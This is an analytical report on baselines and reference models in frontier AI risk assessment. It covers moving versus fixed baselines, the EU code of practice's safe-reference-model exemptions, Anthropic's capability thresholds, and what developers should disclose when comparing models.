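The moving rule limits the size of each term in this sum, but not the number of terms.

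Unlike a moving baseline, a fixed baseline caps the total gain, wherever the developer sets the limit. A limit of 5 points in total is much tighter than 5 points per release, but a developer could keep the fixed baseline and set the limit at 40. All ten releases would then pass, and the eleventh would fail.

A limit on the gain per release also favours frequent releases. A model 8 points better than the last one fails, but it would pass if the developer first released a version 4 points better. A limit on the gain per year would prevent this.

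The total rises faster if several developers compare their models with the best one on the market. Suppose five developers take turns, each releases two models a year, and each new model is 4 points better than the best so far. The ten steps then take one year. Each developer's second model is 20 points above its first, but it stays within the 5-point limit because four rivals have raised the baseline by 16 points in the meantime.

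The size of a step also doesn't show whether it is the dangerous one. If an amateur needs a model that scores at least 60 to break into a certain kind of system, the eighth release, which goes from 58 to 62, matters more than the others, even though its gain over the previous model is the same size as theirs.

Percentage limits make the problem worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. With a moving baseline, percentages also compound. If cyberattacks cost a country $100 million a year and each release is allowed to add 5%, ten releases can raise the cost to $163 million. The first release can add $5 million, and the tenth almost $8 million.

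### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) names the two kinds of baseline that developers use to estimate marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it moves whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

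Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline was used. The baseline matters because the statement "our new model adds little risk" could be accurate for the tenth release in the example when measured against a post-AI baseline (+4), but very inaccurate when measured against the starting model (+40). Alaga and Chen warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe while the models' combined risk becomes unacceptable.

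Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last is the hardest, because the total comes from many companies' models.

"Pre-AI" is a slightly misleading name for a 2023 baseline, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year. A comparison with 2023 therefore leaves out any risk that models had already added by then.

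*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a post-AI baseline could include the company's own models or only its competitors'. If a developer's last model scored 60, the best rival scores 50 and the new model scores 64, the increase is 4 points when the baseline includes the developer's own model and 14 when it doesn't. Including its own models makes each of a developer's releases look safer, because the previous release has already raised the baseline. Counting models that competitors are expected to release would be worse, because each company might then justify reckless behavior partly by expecting the same from the others.

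*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with established risk management, in which organisations typically have explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable. If a developer had such a limit on total risk, its choice of baseline for a single release would matter less.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls the accumulation of small increases "risk creep". It adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone. If that developer releases a model 20 points above the previous best, other developers can release equally dangerous models and report that they have added no risk.

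### The case for a moving baseline

A moving baseline reflects what is already available when the developer releases the model. Suppose the best AI of 2023 scored 20 on a hacking test, a model that anyone can download today scores 68, and the new model scores 70. The gain is 50 points against the fixed 2023 baseline and 2 points against the moving one. Since criminals could use the downloadable model anyway, the 2-point gain is the better estimate of what this release changes.

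The Frontier Model Forum points out that the world also changes for reasons that have little to do with AI. A comparison with 2023 overstates the danger if companies have since fixed most of the software flaws an attacker could have used then, and understates it if they have put more of their equipment online.

The Forum also objects that a fixed standard could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that developers might not be able to keep to one without industry-wide or international standards. Its members have a commercial interest in this argument, but the problem is real. The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as those of the current ecosystem, and share enough information about their safeguards to make that possible. But that baseline moves, so the commitment would weaken if the ecosystem's standards did.

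Fixed baselines also become harder to use with age. Developers withdraw old models, so evaluators may be unable to run them on new tests. Even if an evaluator has kept a copy, a model from 2023 would score close to zero on many tests hard enough to challenge the models of 2026. A score that low doesn't show whether the old model was nearly able to do the tasks or far from it.

### Safe reference models in the EU's code of practice

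The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a comparison with earlier models and sets conditions on which models count. Independent experts prepared the voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the most advanced models.

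Under that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts such a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Appendix 2 lets the signatory skip parts of this work if the new model is no more dangerous than a suitable earlier one. The signatory makes this comparison separately for each type of risk, so a model might qualify for the reduced assessment on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

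The signatory first needs a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

- It came onto the market before the chapter's publication. Otherwise, it must have completed the full assessment with its risks judged acceptable, and the AI Office, the EU body that receives these assessments, must have its report.
- The signatory has sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards.
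- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

- The signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On all the relevant quick benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
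- No known difference between the models could be expected to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is higher.

The signatory must also use a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and missing information about the reference. The code gives no figure, but to be 95% confident that the new model isn't the better one, the signatory would want it to score about 1.645 standard errors lower than the reference. In the earlier example of a 500-question test, that is 1.645 × 2.9 = 4.8 points, or 2.3 points if the signatory compares the models question by question.

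The condition that no score exceed the reference model's is strict. If a new model is exactly as capable as the reference and no scores tie, its chance of scoring lower on all of ten independent tests is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The allowance for negligible errors makes the condition easier to meet, but the models most likely to qualify are clearly weaker ones, such as a small version of a developer's main model.

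A signatory whose model qualifies gains several exemptions:

- It doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the model as part of the full assessment.
- After the release, it doesn't have to give such evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.
- It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model.
- It can skip the update that the code otherwise requires every six months for a signatory's most capable models, provided that the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified.

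The signatory must still send the AI Office a report justifying its choice of reference model and its claim that the new model is similarly safe.

A reference can later lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows its risks were not acceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another reference or to complete everything it skipped. This rule doesn't require the signatory to withdraw the exempted model in the meantime. But a serious incident involving the reference can oblige the signatory to update its report on the exempted model sooner, because the two count as similar models under the code.

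### Whether small increases can add up under the code

The allowance for minor increases could let risk accumulate if each exempted model could serve as the reference for the next. If a signatory treats a 4-point increase as minor and an 8-point increase as material, all ten releases in the opening example might then avoid the full assessment.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* seems to prevent this, although it doesn't address the question directly. A reference must either predate the chapter or have completed the full assessment, and an exempted model has not completed all of it. The six-month rule refers to the "previously exempted" parts that the signatory may later have to complete. On this reading, the second release has to be compared with the original reference. It is 8 points higher, so it needs a full assessment and can then be the reference for the third. Five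 of the ten releases would get a full assessment.

This is an interpretation of the text. A signatory could argue instead that an exempted model counts as having completed the assessment, because the signatory has done everything the code requires for that model. The chain of small increases would then be possible again, unless the AI Office rejected the signatory's justification.

Even on the stricter reading, capability rises by 40 points over the ten releases. The code limits that total only through the decision, at each full assessment, about whether the risks are acceptable. Signatories set the criteria for that decision themselves. They normally define risk levels by capability and include at least one level the model hasn't reached, so a company can add a higher level when a new model reaches the top one.

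### Why a rival's model rarely qualifies

In the earlier example, a new model scores 70 on a hacking test, its predecessor 60 and a rival 78. The new model would pass the benchmark condition if compared with the rival but fail if compared with its predecessor, so the choice of reference determines whether it can get the exemptions.

The visibility condition usually rules out using a rival's model as the reference. Under the code, a signatory automatically counts as having enough visibility into its own models. For another developer's model, this is true only if the signatory has all the information it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Developers of closed models keep these secret. A signatory could try to show that it has enough visibility without them, but it would still have to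 know about the rival model's architecture and safeguards, and it would need a wider safety margin for whatever it didn't know. So Anthropic could hardly use OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as a reference, and OpenAI would have the same difficulty with Claude Fable 5.2.

A downloadable model's parameters are available, but other necessary information may not be. The model also has to meet the first condition. Moonshot and DeepSeek are not on the European Commission's list of signatories, so their recent models qualify only if the companies completed the assessment anyway and sent the AI Office a report. A signatory would therefore struggle to point to a careless rival under Appendix 2, as it could under a competitor clause.

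The code is more permissive about protecting models from theft. A model is exempt from the chapter's security requirements if at least one downloadable model is more capable, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free. This baseline moves, since a developer's duty to protect a model can end when someone else releases a stronger one for download. Williams and colleagues note that the code seems to permit comparisons with rivals' open models for security, but that it is less clear whether it permits them for safeguards against harmful use.

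### Anthropic's 2023 baseline

A fixed baseline is particularly useful for deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic harm. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists worldwide. A footnote gives a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

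Without the footnote, the first model to reach the threshold could prevent equally capable later models from reaching it, much as under Meta's definition of "critical". If one model reached the threshold in 2027 and an equally capable one followed in 2028, the second would not replace a specialist, because a team could already use the first model. Compared with the world of 2023, both models reach the threshold.

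Anthropic uses the 2023 baseline only to determine whether a model has reached the threshold, and can still consider competitors when it decides what to do next. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier version of the policy similarly used a fixed 2023 baseline for risk before safeguards and applied the exception for competitors only to the safeguards.

A comparison with a fixed baseline gets more hypothetical every year. An evaluator can give one group of volunteers a new model and another group a model from 2023, but the second group may have already learned from newer models, which would make the new model's advantage look smaller than it is.

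### Twice the usual rate of progress

One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on rates of progress instead of scores. Anthropic considers the threshold met in this way if it observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at twice the rate of both of the following:

- the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research;
- the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such a contribution.

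It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to further acceleration if it continued.

"Double" here means as much progress in one year as in two years at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of the methods each triple in the baseline year, for a combined factor of 9. Two such years give a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so a year of doubled progress means a factor of 81 rather than 18.

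The first baseline, the fastest past rate, is a record, so it can rise but never fall. It stops rising once AI contributes significantly to research, because new records no longer count. The other baseline, the expected rate, might rise if Anthropic buys more chips or fall if new ideas become harder to find.

An earlier version of the policy, from February 2026, used a fixed period instead. Anthropic described the threshold as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Suppose AI advanced by 10 points a year on some index in 2018–2024, its fastest sustained rate without AI's help was 15, and it now advances by 22. That is 2.2 times the 2018–2024 rate but only about 1.5 times the record, so switching to the record as the baseline would put AI below a doubling threshold it had passed. A developer can still change a fixed baseline by rewriting the policy, although in this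 case Anthropic published each change.

According to Zinner, Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and METR calculated from the private version that it was 1.97. If the baseline rate had been 1.5% lower, the same progress would have counted as a doubling. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

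The baseline can also depend on what caused earlier progress. Anthropic was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 came mainly from factors other than AI. If that faster rate lasted for three generations of models, it could become the baseline for later years. If AI had caused the speed-up, the baseline would stay at the older, slower rate. Whether progress in 2026 counts as a doubling could therefore depend on a judgement about 2025.

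The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, which makes it possible to act before benchmark evidence arrives. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, but outsiders can't check the forecasts behind that statement. As Zinner notes, the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

### Requiring both comparisons or either one

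Anthropic could have required a doubling against either baseline instead of both. With an actual rate *a*, an expected rate *e* and a fastest past rate *f*, the two rules are:

- both: *a* ≥ 2 × max(*e*, *f*);
- either: *a* ≥ 2 × min(*e*, *f*).

So "both" compares progress with the higher baseline and "either" compares it with the lower one. In the first two invented cases below, the choice reverses the result. The rates are in index points a year.

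| Case | Expected without AI | Fastest past rate | Actual rate | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 6 | 15 | 14 | No | Yes |
| Developer buys far more chips | 20 | 12 | 26 | No | Yes |
| AI speeds up research | 12 | 14 | 30 | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, AI has more than doubled the rate of progress, from 6 to 14, but progress is still slower than it once was. Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 partly to settle whether such a case should count. It decided against counting it because the slowdown from other causes might continue to offset the help from AI, so progress might not accelerate. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, but someone who mainly wants to know how much research already depends on AI would prefer "either", or the expected rate alone.

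In the second case, most of the increase comes from buying chips. Comparing progress only with past progress would raise a false alarm. Comparing it with the expected rate prevents this, and Anthropic's separate condition about the role of automation probably would too.

Requiring both comparisons to show a doubling produces fewer false alarms than requiring only one, but misses more real doublings. Suppose each comparison detects 80% of real doublings and wrongly shows one 10% of the time when there is none. If their errors are independent, requiring both detects 64% of real doublings and gives false alarms 1% of the time, while requiring only one detects 96% and gives false alarms 19% of the time. The difference would be smaller in practice, because both comparisons use the same measurement of actual progress, so their errors would tend to occur together. For a catastrophic risk, the extra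 false alarms from requiring only one may well be worth accepting.

Requiring both conditions is less cautious here, because meeting the threshold triggers extra precautions, but it is more cautious when a rule grants permission. A developer could combine a moving and a fixed baseline by allowing a release only if the model is no more than 5 points above the previous one and no more than 20 above the starting model. This is the same as raising an alarm when the model exceeds either limit. In the example of ten releases, the first five pass, and the sixth fails because it is 24 points above the starting model, although it is only 4 above the fifth.

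## What a report should disclose about its reference models

A developer that reports a 10-point gain on a hacking test may have measured it against its own previous model, a rival's model, or a model from 2023. It may then have used a different reference model to decide whether to release the new one. Readers can check the gain only if the developer tells them which models it used and how it tested them. The EU's code of practice and several voluntary standards already ask for part of this information.

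### What rules and standards ask for

Under the European Commission's code of practice, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that the safety chapter covers. They must explain how the model's capabilities and training differ from those of other models they have put on the market. For each relevant test, they must also compare the scores with human performance (where applicable), between versions of the model, and between test settings. If they rely on a safe reference model, they must justify that choice.

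The code doesn't specifically require the report to include a rival's score, though it lists the capabilities of other models on the market among the things a signatory might study for background on a risk. In the example with scores of 60, 70 and 78, the developer would have to describe what had changed since its previous model, but could normally leave out the rival's 78.

That probably changes if the developer's case for release depends on the rival model. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, if a developer argues that criminals gain nothing because a better rival model is already available, it would have to update its report if that model were withdrawn.

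The public may see little of this, because signatories publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary has to include only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, require large developers to publish documents on how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic deals with SB 53's thresholds in compliance documents separate from its main safety policy.

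Federal guidance is voluntary. The draft that NIST released for comment in January 2026 recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* adds that common ways of analysing benchmarks may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance, or misjudge uncertainty.

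*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft and gives more specific advice on comparisons. The network, whose members are the EU and nine countries including the United States and the United Kingdom, advises evaluators to score every model's answers with the same criteria and graders. Prompts and settings can sometimes differ, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back, and an evaluator may want to know what each can do at its best. The network also suggests human or AI baselines where they fit the purpose of the test, for instance to show whether a score of 10% is strong or poor.

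*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers, in their own reports, describe benchmarks of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a developer should state which versions of the model it tested, how many times it ran the test, and how uncertain the scores are. The paper generally prefers human experts as the baseline, partly because people's performance is "a more static comparison point" than the latest AI scores. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible, and provide and explain another point of comparison. The model's predecessor alone would probably meet that last requirement.

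*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) applies a checklist to 115 human baselines and identifies shortcomings in how researchers produced them.

Published results fall far short of such standards. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported one, the scores diverged by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These cases are a small and perhaps unusual part of the data, and different settings may explain many of the gaps. But readers often can't tell whether they do, because 96.5% of the model-benchmark-metric combinations lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce the result. A developer that copies a rival's score to calculate a gain may be using a number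 that another evaluator would have measured quite differently. Under Reuel and colleagues' framework, reports should compare models in a standard way and explain how the choice of models affects rankings.

### What developers have promised

OpenAI has promised to acknowledge publicly if it relaxes safeguards because of another developer's model. Outsiders will be able to check such a decision only if OpenAI also names the model and gives the evidence about it.

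Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which covers absolute risk by default. For each type of threat, Anthropic analyses the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

Anthropic must publish the comparison with competitors only if it judges the industry's total risk to be high. If it relied on a rival's model in its reasoning but judged that risk to be moderate, it would still have to document any considerations material to its analysis, but it wouldn't have to publish the full comparison.

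Anthropic also promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. This catches small gains that add up between analyses, but the baseline still changes with each regular report, because the report covers all the models Anthropic has released by then.

### What readers need to know

None of these documents gives a complete list of what to disclose about a reference model. Most of the items in the table follow from ways comparisons have gone wrong, and the last column shows which items were proposed in a source and which are inferences.

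| What to disclose | What can go wrong without it | Origin of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Version of each reference model, and the date of its test | A developer updates a model without renaming it, so the gain depends on which version it tested | McCaslin and colleagues ask for versions; the date is an inference |
| Why each model is there, and which obvious candidates are missing | A report mentions the rival that the new model beats and omits the one it trails | McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to explain a non-human comparison; the list of omissions is an inference |
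| Prompt, software, number of attempts, thinking time and safeguards | One model gets more attempts or better software | McCaslin and colleagues ask for this about the tested model; extending it to every reference is an inference |
| Whether the developer ran the reference model or copied its score | The copied score is out of date or too low | Reuel and colleagues record who reported each score; the rest is an inference |
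| The gain over each reference, with its interval | A lead is small enough to be due to chance | McCaslin and colleagues ask for intervals on scores; intervals on gains are an inference |
| Whether the sign differs between references | "Improved" hides a shortfall | Inference |
| Which reference the release decision rested on | A developer advertises one comparison and decides by another | Anthropic promises this for some comparisons with competitors; the general rule is an inference |

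Hundreds of models exist, so a report needs to limit which ones count as obvious candidates. A reasonable minimum is the model existing users will move from, the rival with the best published score on the same test, and the best model anyone can download. A developer that leaves one of these out can usually explain why in a sentence. Someone who already pays for the predecessor may not care if the downloadable model is missing, but someone buying software for a hospital will notice.

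McCaslin and colleagues cite an earlier complaint that companies had made their models look better by comparing them with competitors' out-of-date scores. A test date next to each score would make this easy to spot.

### The example filled in

Suppose the scores of 60, 70 and 78 come from a hacking test with 500 tasks. The developer reran the predecessor and compared the results task by task. The new model solved 75 tasks that the predecessor failed, and failed 25 that the predecessor solved. The developer copied the rival's score from that model's system card. The other details in the table are also invented.

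| | Predecessor | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Version | March release, as updated in July | May release |
| Reason for including it | Existing users will move from it | Highest published score on this test on 1 September |
| Score | 60% | 78% |
| Source of the score | Developer's own run, 10 September | Rival's system card, May |
| Attempts per task | 1 | Not stated |
| Safeguards during the test | Off | Off |
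| New model's gain | +10 points | −8 points |
| 95% interval | +6.2 to +13.8 | −13.4 to −2.6 |
| Role in the release decision | Main comparison | None |

Below the table, the developer would add that the measured change is positive against one reference model and negative against the other. It would also say that it left out the best downloadable model and why.

The interval for the rival is wider because the developer has only the rival's total score. But the missing number of attempts matters more than the width of the interval. If the rival had three independent attempts at each task, and every task was equally hard for it, a 78% score would mean that it solves only about 40% of tasks on a single attempt:

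1 − (1 − 0.396)³ ≈ 0.78.

The new model, which had one attempt, would then be 30 points ahead of the rival instead of 8 points behind. The interval accounts only for chance, so it doesn't reflect this possibility. Until the developer knows the settings, it should say that it doesn't know which of the two models is ahead.

An advertisement is too short for such a table, but it can still give the three scores: "70%, up from 60% for our March model; the best rival we know of reports 78%." The table can go in the system card.

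### The reference-sensitivity band

*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, October 2026) proposes reporting how much a score depends on the reference answers a benchmark uses to mark a system's output. The method keeps the output the same and changes the reference answers, and it doesn't involve reference models.

The benchmark tests whether a system can find personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators independently marked nearly all of the 24,939 texts, and the official answer key is based on their work. Experts later marked 2,628 of the texts, about a tenth, again from scratch, so those texts have two defensible answer keys.

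Kulshreshtha and colleagues scored each annotator's markings with both keys, as if a system had produced them. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of marked items that are correct with the share of correct items that the annotator marked.

| | Official key | Expert key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.6 | 86.7 | 4.95 |
| Annotator B | 88.8 | 86.8 | 2.00 |

A was 2.8 points ahead of B with the official key, but practically level with it when the expert key was used. In Hindi, the same change of key took A from 4.0 points ahead to 1.3 points behind. That deficit could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that B was better, but the change in the gap was too large for chance to explain easily.

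The cause was an undocumented default setting. When the annotators disagreed and nobody resolved it, the official key matched A's answer in 98.7% of cases, so A was partly marked against A's own answers.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues suggest publishing a *reference-sensitivity band* beside a benchmark's scores, to show how much changing the answer key can move them. They set the band at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the largest overall change, which gives 6.3 points. The same calculation for B gives 3.4 points, and the difference reflects how much the official key had copied from A. They warn that the band is descriptive, not a test of significance, and that another benchmark might have a much smaller one. People produced the scored outputs, so nobody knows whether AI models' scores would move as much.

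Changing the answer key can reverse the order of two systems because it moves their scores by different amounts, while subtracting a different reference model's score shifts both equally and leaves their order unchanged. A developer could publish a band for the example, from −8 to +10, but listing each gain would be more informative.

Benchmarks that compare every model with one anchor model are a closer parallel, because a new anchor can also move different models' scores by different amounts. Their makers could keep each model's answers fixed, repeat the judging with several anchors, and report how far the win rates and ranks move. Kulshreshtha and colleagues don't propose this, but it extends their idea.

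### Cost and access

Running two reference models alongside the new one roughly triples the amount of testing. The International Network recognises that evaluators must balance thoroughness against cost, and considers whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice an open question.

A developer needs to re-run reference models only for the system card numbers that support a headline claim or a release decision, and part of the test may be enough. In the example, one model succeeded and the other failed on a fifth of the tasks, and the gain was 10 points. If those rates held, about 150 randomly chosen tasks, less than a third of the full test, would give the developer an 80% chance of confirming that the new model scores higher than its predecessor. Confirming a 2-point gain would take thousands of tasks, so it may be less work and more honest to say that the models are about level.

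Rivals' closed models are harder to test than a developer's own, because the developer can usually buy access to them but can't switch off their safeguards. On a hacking test, refusals may therefore lower a rival's score. Suppose the rival refuses 20 of every 100 tasks and solves 65 of the other 80. The developer would record 65%, which is below the new model's 70%, even if the rival would score 78% without refusals. If the developer also reports the refusals, readers can see that the rival might have scored anywhere from 65% to 85% without them, so it's uncertain which model would have scored higher.

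A government evaluator with access to both models could make a better comparison, as could developers that agree to test each other's models. Otherwise, a copied score is still useful if the developer labels it as copied. If the two scores come from very different test settings, the developer should report both without calculating the difference.

### Naming the references in advance

A developer that chooses its references after seeing the results can report a gain that is due only to chance. Suppose ten rivals are as good as the new model, with a true score of 70% on a 500-task test. Each measured score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too low on average. A developer that compared its model only with that rival would report, on average, a 3-point gain where none exists. Models taking the same test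 tend to have similar errors, which would shrink the effect but not remove it.

The remedy is to name the reference models before testing. The developer could publish the list or give a dated copy to an outside body. McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask developers to state what would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered this in advance. Extending that request to reference models is this report's inference.

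A rule would work better than a list of names, because new models come out so often. For example, a developer could commit to comparing its model with:

- its most recent model in the same price class;
- the highest-scoring model from any other developer on the same test;
- the highest-scoring downloadable model.

The rule also needs a cut-off date. A rival released after that date doesn't make the report wrong if the report states the date. Each of Anthropic's risk reports similarly describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. A lead can disappear in less than 30 days, as Claude Fable 5.2's did, so developers should put the date in the claim itself, as in "the highest score we know of on 1 September".

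Naming reference models in advance doesn't stop a developer from choosing ones it expects to be weak. Many rivals' scores are already public, so the developer can often guess the result. An industry-wide rule written by a standards body would leave less room for this. A developer should be free to add references later, such as when an important rival appears during testing, as long as it marks them as additions and still reports the original set.

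Each reference model added to a report brings another comparison that could produce a false alarm. A report could use two or three main references and put the others in an appendix, which would give readers less noise to interpret.

### Dangerous details

Publishing too much detail about a test of a model's weapons or hacking abilities could help people who want to cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Anthropic says it will disclose each redaction in the public version of a risk report and try to give a brief reason for it.

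Most items in a disclosure table, such as the date of a test or the width of an interval, are of little use to criminals. But naming the rival model can help them choose which model to use if the table shows that it is 8 points better at hacking and has weak safeguards. If that isn't already widely known, the developer could call it "a rival model available to the public" and have the third party confirm its identity, its score and the test settings. The developer should still publish which model scored higher and by roughly how much, since readers need this to judge the release.

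Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to omit these details, because a developer can say which version it tested and how many attempts the model had without revealing how it trained the model. The developer may be embarrassed to print −8 beside +10, but an accurate report needs both figures.

### Two baselines for a release decision

For decisions about dangerous abilities, a developer should report a fixed baseline beside a current one. Alaga and Chen recommend stating which kind of baseline a marginal risk estimate uses, and reporting both goes a step further. Suppose the best AI of 2023 scored 20 on the hacking test, and the developer's rule allows a release if the model is no more than 5 points above its reference:

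| Reference | New model's gain | Result under the 5-point rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI of 2023 (20) | +50 | Fail |
| Predecessor (60) | +10 | Fail |
| Rival (78) | −8 | Pass |

If the developer releases the model because of the comparison with the rival, its report should include the two failures. The developer could defend the decision by arguing that a 5-point limit makes sense only for a current baseline, and that a separate limit covers the total gain since 2023. Readers could then ask how far the model is from that second limit.

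For the reason McCaslin and colleagues give, human experts can serve as the fixed baseline instead of an old AI model, which may be unavailable or score close to zero on a modern test. The developer would need to record how it chose the experts and whether they could use AI, because experts who can use a 2026 model are a moving baseline too.

A developer that relies on a rival's model should also state what would change its decision, in line with the EU code's requirement to name the conditions under which a justification fails. The rival might withdraw its model or strengthen its safeguards, or independent tests might lower the model's score. If such tests put the rival's model at 65 instead of 78, the new model would score 5 points higher than the rival's on hacking, and the developer would have to decide again whether to keep the new model on the market.
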